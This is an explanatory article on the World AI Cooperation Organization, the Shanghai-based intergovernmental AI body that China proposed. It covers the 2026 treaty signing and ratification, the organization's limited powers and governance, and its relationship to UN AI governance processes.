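# The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO): China's intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai

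## How a Chinese proposal became a signed treaty

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November the Chinese government counted 38 "founding members", its label for states that have signed. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to do so. WAICO was not yet operating at that point, and Chinese officials were still talking about preparations for it.

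WAICO is separate from WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai with exhibition halls, forums and invited speakers. Several Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government founded WAIC in 2018 to bring AI companies, researchers and developers together, according to *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*, a report from Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai. More than 1,100 companies showed products at the 2026 conference. States do not become members of WAIC. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations differ by one letter, Li proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference, and governments signed the agreement the day before the 2026 conference opened.

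### Signature, ratification and entry into force

An intergovernmental organization, such as the World Health Organization, is a body that states create by treaty and join as members. It normally has a legal existence separate from its members, so it can hire staff, own property and make agreements in its own name, within the limits its treaty sets. Governments can hold a conference or issue a joint declaration without creating such a body. A treaty takes longer than either and usually involves three steps.

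A minister or ambassador first signs the treaty, which signals that the government accepts the text and means to join. If the treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not oblige the state to carry it out, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty usually sets how many ratifications it needs to enter into force, which is when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it.

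Years can pass between these steps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, has its own AI treaty. The European Union signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it about twenty months later, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry. The entry lists no ratification by Canada or Japan, which signed in February 2025. In September 2025, ratifications by Morocco and Sierra Leone took the United Nations treaty on the high seas past the 60 it needed, and it was due to take effect the following January, according to AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*.

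China's foreign ministry calls a state a founding member of WAICO from the day it signs the treaty, so a government could hold that title for years without ratifying.

### From principles to a proposal

The idea for WAICO goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. The initiative had no staff or members, and WAICO is supposed to supply both. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 text, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

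Li Qiang proposed the organization at the opening ceremony of the 2025 conference. More than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations attended the ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China released its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

Li gave two main reasons. He said that AI governance was fragmented, with countries far apart in their rules and ideas about regulation, and he wanted a framework that most of them could accept. He also warned that a few countries and companies might end up monopolizing AI. These reasons support rather different organizations, one that writes common rules and one that spreads the technology.

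At first, rule-writing was at least as prominent as the organization's other planned work. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, officials had shifted their emphasis towards training and technology for developing countries.

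China had Shanghai in mind from the start. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that officials described the city as the provisional seat and cited its "first-mover advantage in AI". They also invited other countries to join the preparatory work. The stated reason is weak, since several other cities could claim the same advantage. But Shanghai already hosted the conference, and states that propose an organization and offer to host it usually choose one of their own cities.

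### The year of preparation

Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific, in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said he hoped WAICO would provide "public goods" on AI, meaning benefits open to every country, through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It was the first time China's top leader had formally put the plan to a multilateral summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The proposal had not changed much since July, but with Xi as its sponsor, other governments could now assume that Beijing meant to see it through.

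China gave its next official update on 17 June 2026, a month before the signing. At a State Council Information Office press conference to present a white paper on global governance, officials said that China was speeding up the establishment of WAICO. The choice of Shanghai was still tentative, according to the state broadcaster CGTN.

Very little is public about how the agreement was drafted. Chinese officials invited others to take part, but the official announcements of June and July 2026 name no state that worked on the draft and mention no negotiating conference. Before the day of the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

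Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for his country. The Indonesian news agency ANTARA reported that he was acting on a directive President Prabowo Subianto had issued at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony. An Indonesian deputy minister was also due to attend an "informal preparatory session" on WAICO's establishment while the delegation was in Shanghai, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership*.

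It seems likelier that China wrote most of the draft and sounded out governments one at a time than that governments negotiated it jointly, though the evidence is mostly the absence of any report of a joint negotiation. A directive three days ahead fits this account, but Indonesia may still have helped shape the text, because officials often negotiate for months before a president gives final approval.

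### The signing in Shanghai

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China at a ceremony on 16 July 2026, which Guterres attended. The other signatories ranged from deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan to a deputy head of the Russian president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The agreement confirmed Shanghai, until then the provisional choice, as the organization's seat.

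The two official accounts of that evening use different tenses. The ministry wrote that WAICO "is" an independent intergovernmental international organization, while Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it "will be" one. The future tense fits better because no country had yet ratified the treaty.

Xi announced the creation of WAICO the next day in his speech at the opening of the conference. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. He called the organization China's answer to the call of the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific) and predicted that it would be a milestone in the history of AI. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but China often uses the phrase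 to criticize American limits on technology exports.

Xi also made several specific pledges in the same speech, as 李 (2026) reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It would set up centers for applied AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. Xi made these pledges on behalf of China, and they depend on its budget and ministries, so they can go ahead whether or not WAICO begins operating.

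News coverage of those two days often treated the organization as if it already existed, and some headlines described it as "launched" or "created". Chinese state media were more careful by the weekend. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report of 19 July, described the signing as important progress at one stage of the process. It said the agreement laid a political and legal basis for the organization's formal establishment and later operation, both of which were still to come. The report added that China and the other founding members would work to get the organization running as early as possible.

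Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the 2026 conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), and 29 countries signed the treaty. The difference between these figures does not show how many governments declined to sign, because the larger one includes organizations and many delegations had presumably come for the conference. Still, most of the states that sent representatives did not sign the treaty that week.

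### From 29 signatories to 38

Eight more states signed within about two weeks. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other five signed through their embassies in China. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, also counts 29 states and then eight more, but describes the later group as "acceding". These eight signed the treaty, whereas accession in treaty law means joining without having signed first.

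That makes 37 countries, but on 3 November an official of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told a press conference that 38 had joined as founding members, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). The foreign ministry used the same number six days later, and neither named the extra country.

Three accounts suggest that China was one of the 29 countries, and so is not the missing one. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, counts China among the 29. Xinhua's report of 17 July names Wang Yi as signing for China and then lists some of "the other countries", which only makes sense if China was one of the 29. AsiaOne names six countries and adds ten African and twelve Asian ones, for a total of 28,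 so China could be the twenty-ninth if it is not among the twelve. The foreign ministry's report on the ceremony, however, mentions Wang's signature first and the representatives of 29 countries in a separate paragraph. This could mean that China was not one of the 29, in which case the sum would be 30 plus eight, exactly 38.

More likely, one other state signed between the end of July and early November with little or no publicity. It is unclear which state this was.

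### China's ratification and the stage reached

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the Chinese legislature's powers between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. At the same closing meeting, it also passed a law against cross-border corruption, a law on Antarctic activities and a revised Water Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). The decision on WAICO, in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence approving the agreement that the government's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July. It sets no date for entry into force.

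On 9 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify and that this showed its sincerity about moving the preparations forward. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), a report from another signatory country, also described China as the first. Guo added that more countries were welcome to join and that China would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning body, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Capacity building means helping a country to develop and use AI itself, through training, equipment and advice.

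China's ratification was the easiest to get, because China had proposed the organization, had offered to host it and faced no serious chance of defeat in its own legislature. It shows that Beijing is still committed, but we can infer very little from it about the other 37 governments. Some of them will have to take the agreement through parliaments with other priorities, and a few may be satisfied with having signed. How much this matters depends on how many ratifications the agreement needs, which the official summaries leave out. 孙 and 周 list the subjects that the text covers, including the organization's purposes, structure, decision procedures and membership, but give no threshold. If the threshold is low, a handful of China's close partners could bring WAICO into legal existence within months.

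As of 5 December 2026, the founding agreement has 38 signatories by China's count. The only publicly reported ratification is China's, and there is no public report that the agreement has entered into force.

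## What the organization is for and what powers it has

WAICO has very broad aims but, judging by the published summaries of its founding agreement, modest powers. It plans to spread AI skills and technology to developing countries, connect AI suppliers with users, and support the United Nations. No power to give orders to a government or company appears in the official summaries or in the fuller description by SESEC, the European standards project.

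SESEC's sources include a copy of the agreement on the website of the Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy. The Chinese and Russian summaries are each a few sentences long. They are good evidence of the organization's purpose but weaker evidence of its powers, because a treaty power can depend on whether the drafters wrote "may" or "shall", and summaries often omit that kind of detail.

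### Beneficial, safe and fair

The organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The ministry did not define those words, but SESEC's description of the aim includes closing the gap between countries with and without AI, creating a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, and reducing risks. "Fair" therefore seems to refer mostly to fairness between countries. In Europe and the United States, people who write about fair AI more often mean that a system should treat individuals equally, for example when it screens job applicants.

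Two other accounts of the agreement give a similar list. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three objectives: wider cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, better access to AI technology and services, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. The Russian state news agency Sputnik gave nearly the same three in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The two lists are so similar that both probably drew on the agreement or on one Russian government summary of it.

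An international organization does not have a power merely because that power would serve its aims. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO) about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. WHO's objective is the health of all peoples, which nuclear weapons damage, but the court reasoned that states give each organization particular functions, and ruling on the legality of weapons was not one of WHO's. The court does allow some unwritten powers. In 1949 it held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although the UN Charter has no article on the matter, because the UN could not do its work otherwise.

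By that reasoning, WAICO could probably hire a university to teach a course even if no article mentions universities, but it could not inspect a company's data center merely because its aims include the word "safe".

### From thirteen points to three priorities

In July 2026 CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster, set out the organization's planned work in more detail, citing unnamed sources. Capacity building comes first, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO would also match supply with demand by helping countries that have a use for AI find companies, tools or experts in other countries. This includes "AI+", a Chinese policy term for using AI in existing industries and services, and shared open-source software, which anyone may use and change. The remaining priority is supporting the UN.

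China's thirteen-point Action Plan of July 2025 covered much more than WAICO's priorities do. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which gives the full text, is a call to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. It does not mention WAICO, although China announced both on the same day. A subject missing from WAICO's priorities may therefore still be Chinese policy that Beijing pursues in another forum.

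| Subject in the 2025 Action Plan | Where it stands in the 2026 accounts of WAICO |
|---|---|
| Capacity building (point 12) | Top priority, with less about infrastructure |
| Matching supply and demand (one item in point 12) | A priority of its own |
| Support for the UN (point 11) | A priority |
| AI in industry (points 2 and 3) and open source (point 5) | Part of matching supply and demand |
| Technical standards (point 8) | Absent from the priorities, but a main function according to RCC |
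| Safety testing, threat warnings and emergency response (point 10) | A general aim of safe AI, with no program |
| Data (point 6), energy and water use (point 7), public services (point 9) | Absent |
| A role for companies and think tanks (point 13) | Absent from SESEC's list of possible observers |

Safety was cut back the most between the Action Plan and the three priorities that followed a year later. In the plan, China called for a system for testing and assessing AI risks, with different levels of control for different classes of system. It wanted countries to share information about threats and build mechanisms for responding to emergencies. It also asked for more spending on making AI systems interpretable, so that people can find out why a system produced a given result. None of these measures was among the three priorities. WAICO could still take them up under its general aim of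 safe AI, but nobody has announced a program to do so.

WAICO's role in technical standards is less clear. In the Action Plan, China proposed speeding up standards on safety, industry and ethics by relying on existing bodies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Outlook Business reported that the foreign ministry also planned at the time for WAICO to begin with guidelines. The 2026 priorities don't include standards, but RCC lists "harmonizing technical standards" and making AI systems work with one another among WAICO's main functions.

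Both accounts can be right, because a treaty normally lists everything an organization may do, while a statement of priorities covers what it will do first. RCC is a second-hand source, but six of its member states signed the agreement, so it was well placed to know the contents. It seems likely that WAICO has a standards role and that China has chosen not to put it first. "Harmonizing" standards could mean writing new ones in Shanghai or only persuading members to adopt the same ISO standards.

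Even capacity building has become narrower. The Action Plan included data centers, computing power, clean electricity, joint laboratories and shared datasets. CCTV News mentioned no infrastructure, which is the expensive part, although "technical cooperation" could cover some of it.

Data policy was presumably left out because China has a separate World Data Organization in Beijing, which SESEC describes as the counterpart to WAICO in Shanghai. The most likely reason for the overall shift from safety to training is the membership. SESEC notes that most member states have limited technological capabilities, and a government with few AI engineers and no large AI company has more use for courses than for a system to assess models built elsewhere.

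### The Council and the Secretariat

WAICO is to have a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. According to SESEC, the Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organization as an observer. Observers in intergovernmental organizations usually attend meetings and speak but do not vote. SESEC does not list companies, universities or campaign groups as possible observers, though a working group might still invite their experts.

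Suppose the Council wanted a program to train doctors to read scans with AI. It would approve the program and perhaps create a working group of health officials to design it. The Secretariat would then find teachers, sign contracts and report back.

An ordinary member's say in this would depend on who sits on the Council. Many international organizations have an assembly of all members that meets rarely and a smaller board that meets often, as WHO does with its World Health Assembly and 34-person Executive Board. SESEC mentions no assembly for WAICO, so perhaps every member has a seat on the Council. If only some do, the method of choosing them will be one of the most important parts of the agreement.

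The voting rule matters about as much, because under consensus a single government can block a decision, while under majority voting a group of small states can outvote China or Russia. CCTV News reported that members will follow sovereign equality, which suggests one vote per country. That would rule out a system like the International Monetary Fund's, where richer countries have more votes, but it is compatible with either consensus or majority voting. The agreement covers decision procedures, but CCTV News did not describe them.

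Funding also affects who makes decisions in practice. Some organizations require each member to pay a fixed share of the budget, while others depend on voluntary contributions, which donors often restrict to projects they like. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese summaries explain which method WAICO will use. They also omit the legal privileges of its staff, such as protection from lawsuits in the host country, and the procedures for leaving the organization and settling disputes between members. Most founding treaties cover all of these.

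The same accounts do not give the condition for entry into force, but Russia has moved towards meeting it. Sputnik reported that a Russian government decree published on 18 November 2026 accepts the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and governments often use it when they do not need a vote in parliament. China had been the only state reported to have decided to be bound, and its decision is still the only one reported as a ratification. The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty's records and counts the consents.

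Some time after the second round of signings at the end of July, SESEC wrote that WAICO was "still finalizing its leadership and governance".

### Four functions of an international body

Arguments about WAICO often run together several kinds of work that need quite different powers.

Capacity building enables a country to do something with AI that it could not do before. The recipient takes on no duties beyond any it agrees to in return.

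Setting a technical standard means writing a specification for how to build, describe, measure or test something. In 2023, for example, ISO and the IEC published a standard for how an organization should manage its AI systems. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but companies often follow them anyway because their customers expect it.

Rule making creates obligations, usually through a treaty that states negotiate and ratify, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention. A few organizations can make rules themselves. The World Health Organization's assembly, for example, can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that object in time.

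Enforcement means finding out whether someone has broken a rule and imposing a consequence if they have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check for violations. It can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An organization that receives reports from its members but cannot check or punish them has little, if any, enforcement power.

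### A member asks for help training engineers

If Zambia, a founding member, wanted to train two hundred engineers to adapt AI models to local languages, the project would fall under WAICO's first priority. Once the organization is running, its Secretariat could design a course, find a university in another member state to teach it, and pay for it if the budget allows. Under its matching role, it could also look for a company with suitable open-source models. No right to such help appears in any of the summaries, so the Council could presumably turn Zambia down or make it wait.

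At present Zambia would have to ask China directly. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training and seminar places to developing countries, or 1,000 a year. If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. Zambia would then need almost three decades to train its two hundred engineers. China could instead favor WAICO's members or the countries that ask first. Some of the places are for seminars, which can last only days.

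The offer is still useful, because a ministry with no AI specialists gains a lot from its first seven, especially if they then teach others. But this is Chinese aid, and it would show what WAICO itself can do only if the Secretariat took over running it or other members added places.

### Members want a common test for AI models

Governments that buy or license AI systems need a way to check them, and few can afford their own testing laboratory. If, for example, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya asked WAICO for a common test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions, the Council could set up a working group, and experts from the member states could draft the questions and the scoring. The Council could then recommend the test to all members, or send it to ISO and the IEC, which would be closer to the approach in China's Action Plan.

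This is technical standard setting. WAICO has a clear basis for it if RCC's list of functions is accurate. Even without that list, a voluntary test would fit under the sharing of good practice that CCTV News described.

A common test saves the most money when countries accept one another's results, so that a model that passes in Brazil doesn't have to be tested again in Indonesia. China proposed platforms for this mutual recognition in the Action Plan. Mutual recognition requires much more of governments than a shared list of questions does, because they have to trust each other's laboratories and agree on what counts as a dangerous answer. Developers also have to give those laboratories enough access to the model. Agreement should be fairly easy on instructions for making a nerve agent and very hard on political speech.

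The Council would need the power to make rules in order to make the test compulsory, and no summary of the agreement lists that power. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would therefore each have to write the test into their own law, and other members could ignore it.

### A member's company trains a dangerous frontier model

Suppose a company in a member state is training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Early tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the company keeps training it.

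Governments could discuss it at WAICO. Another member might raise the matter in the Council, if the Council's procedures allow, and ask the company's government for information. A working group could advise on precautions. The company's government could refuse to answer, and if the Council decides by consensus, it could also block any statement. The summaries include no power to inspect the company, license its training runs, order it to stop or fine it. In 2025 China proposed sharing threat information and responding to emergencies, which would be useful here, but neither is among the organization's priorities.

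China has presented the lack of such powers as a reason to join. CCTV News described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and reported that membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. That wording could leave room for necessary limits, but since the same report stresses sovereign equality and consultation, each government would probably decide for itself which limits are necessary.

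The way Russia joined supports this reading. Its 1995 law on international treaties requires parliament to ratify any treaty that makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government instead accepted the WAICO agreement by decree, so its lawyers presumably concluded that the Council cannot bind Russia. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from a government that has the text and would bear the consequences of misreading it.

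Members could give WAICO stronger powers later by amending the agreement or by negotiating a separate treaty for it to administer. The IAEA acquired much of its inspection work this way. It opened in 1957, but most countries without nuclear weapons did not have to accept inspections of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted. A comparable step for AI would need the consent of the governments whose companies train frontier models, and within WAICO that means China above all. For now, stopping the company in this example would be up to its own government.

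## How it relates to the United Nations

China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, yet the organization it founded operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted in its report on the Shanghai conference. WAICO's work is easily consistent with China's position as long as it is limited to training and technology. The two begin to conflict if WAICO also writes rules or standards, because governments have started to discuss those at the UN.

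### Three kinds of connection to the UN

Some bodies are part of the UN itself. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can set up a fund, panel or yearly meeting by resolution, and can change or close it the same way. UNICEF, the children's fund, began this way in 1946.

A UN specialized agency, such as WHO or the ITU, has its own treaty, members and budget. It also has an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. The agreement usually lets each side attend the other's meetings and commits both to coordinate their work. An organization can acquire this status long after its founding, as the ITU did, which was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. The IAEA has a similar agreement, although it is not formally a specialized agency.

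Other intergovernmental organizations are independent of the UN. Many, including the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, cite the UN Charter in their founding treaties, but this gives the UN no authority over them. It also adds little to their members' obligations, because Article 103 of the Charter already gives a state's Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties.

In its account of the agreement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as independent and committed to following the purposes of the UN Charter.

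WAICO could still seek closer ties by signing a cooperation agreement with the UN or asking for observer status in the General Assembly. There is no public report of either. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) comes closest, saying that WAICO will stay in touch with other international organizations to "explore appropriate forms of cooperation". A request for observer status would be easy to find, because a member state has to ask for a place on the Assembly's public agenda.

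It is early for WAICO to have formal ties with the UN, since it cannot sign agreements before it legally exists. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, opened in January 2016 and became a UN General Assembly observer only in December 2018.

### How China reconciles the two positions

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Guterres in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said one of WAICO's three main purposes was to support the UN in "playing its primary role" in AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). On this view, governments agree on principles at the UN and WAICO helps carry them out. According to SESEC, WAICO wants to help implement the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

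China has also worked on AI through the UN. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI capacity building, which passed by consensus in 2024, and has promoted the subject at UN headquarters with Zambia. The UN Charter does not prohibit states from pursuing the same goals through another organization.

China's 2023 initiative is harder to reconcile with WAICO, because in it China supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI. China (2025) submitted the initiative to a UN commission on science and technology for a meeting that November, four months after Li Qiang had proposed an organization outside that framework. China most likely chose this route for speed and control. A new UN agency would have needed broad support among 193 states, whereas China could invite any willing government to join an organization based in Shanghai.

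A commentary in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a different justification in November 2026. It repeated Li's point about fragmentation and added that developing countries have too little say in AI governance. This complaint is fair when applied to the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, but much weaker when applied to the UN, where every state now has a place in the discussion. Creating another organization may also well add to the fragmentation.

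### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li's proposal. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on what AI can do and on its benefits and risks. It has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and China and the United States have two each. The Panel publishes a report every year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

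Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Panel (2026) estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Panel has since begun to publish shorter briefs on single themes, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

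The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of one or two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its agenda includes safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source software and ways to make countries' rules compatible. It cannot adopt binding rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

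The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nine days before the WAICO signing. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, several times as many states took part as have signed the WAICO agreement.

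So far the Dialogue has produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw governments converging: AI can help development if countries build real capacity, closing the divides between countries takes sustained investment, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Human rights are one source of division. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while those of Japan and the Group of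 77 and China didn't mention human rights.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Their work will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also widen the mandates of both bodies.

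### What Guterres endorsed

António Guterres attended the signing ceremony on 16 July, but the UN is not a party to the agreement. He spoke at the conference the next day. *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (2026), the published text of his speech, mentions WAICO once, as the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, which Guterres praised as a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership.

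A few lines later, Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Xinhua quoted the sentence about the seat but left out the one about the Global Dialogue. Guterres also asked for full support for two UN projects, a network of centers for AI capacity building and a Global Fund for AI, but did not ask anyone to join WAICO.

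China's account of his meeting with Wang that day is much warmer. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Guterres spoke highly of the plan for WAICO, fully endorsed the main proposals in Xi's speech and said the UN was ready to support WAICO "in playing an important role". He may well have said something close to this, but the account is one side's summary of a private conversation, and the published speech is better evidence of the UN's position.

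The two accounts show goodwill towards WAICO and a willingness to work with it. They do not include a UN mandate, which Guterres had no power to grant, or a statement that AI governance should move to Shanghai. When states signed the convention creating the International Organization for Mediation, which China also hosts, in Hong Kong in 2025, a UN representative told the ceremony, "I warmly congratulate and commend all parties involved", according to the United Nations' *Remarks at Signing Ceremony of the Convention*. That was more explicit praise than WAICO received in the Shanghai speech.

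By November Guterres was pressing for more from the UN's own process. At a summit in Barbados on the 23rd, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries must use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how closely the UN Secretariat works with WAICO.

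### The case that WAICO complements the UN

WAICO's supporters can point out that the UN's two AI bodies deliberate and publish but do not train engineers or supply technology. They were designed this way, and the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources.

The UN plans to close the gap in AI capacity for developing countries, but it is a long way from doing so. At the Geneva meeting it launched an AI Resource Hub, and a mapping of its agencies' work found 508 AI tools in use, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026). The same mapping found the work scattered across many agencies. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centers for the new capacity-building network by July, but Guterres had yet to submit his recommendations for the Global Fund. In *Secretary-General, at First Global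 Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" next to private investment in AI infrastructure.

The next premise is that poorer states need practical help more than another place to talk. The Panel's figures on computing power and the co-chairs' summary are good evidence for this. Scholars at EJIL: Talk! also identified universal access to AI technology as the theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

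Critics can reply that the kind of help a country gets matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that access to tools does not bring equal benefits without data, skills and institutions, and that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A health ministry could learn to run a Chinese company's model and serve its patients better, but still have no way to check the model. This is a good reason for courses to teach testing as well as use, but it applies equally to courses from American companies and does not reduce countries' need for help.

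The argument also holds only if a separate organization can supply the help. A group of willing states can act without waiting for all 193 UN member governments, and China has engineers, money and openly available models. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global. Permanent offices with staff who know the region could achieve more than occasional training trips to China.

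However, these are mostly reasons for China to help, which it could do without a new treaty. It could offer its 5,000 training places through the UN network, to which it has already nominated a center. To justify a treaty, WAICO would have to add something, such as contributions from other members or a say for recipients in what the courses cover. Whether it will is the least certain part of the case, because WAICO has no published budget and has not yet run a course.

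### The case that it competes

WAICO's aims overlap heavily with the Dialogue's agenda. Both include safe AI, capacity building and open-source software, and the Dialogue's work on making national rules compatible is close to the standards role that RCC attributes to WAICO. Governments could therefore take a subject to whichever body suits them better, which lawyers call forum shopping. Human rights are on the Dialogue's agenda but absent from the published summaries of WAICO's aims, so a government that dislikes the subject might prefer WAICO.

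Overlap is normal, however. The G7 and the OECD also work on AI governance, and the Dialogue is supposed to connect such efforts. Governments can avoid the subject of human rights at the UN too, as the Group of 77's statement in Geneva shows. The overlap in training is probably harmless, since there is far more demand than either body can meet. Overlap in standards is a more serious problem, because a company cannot easily follow two that conflict.

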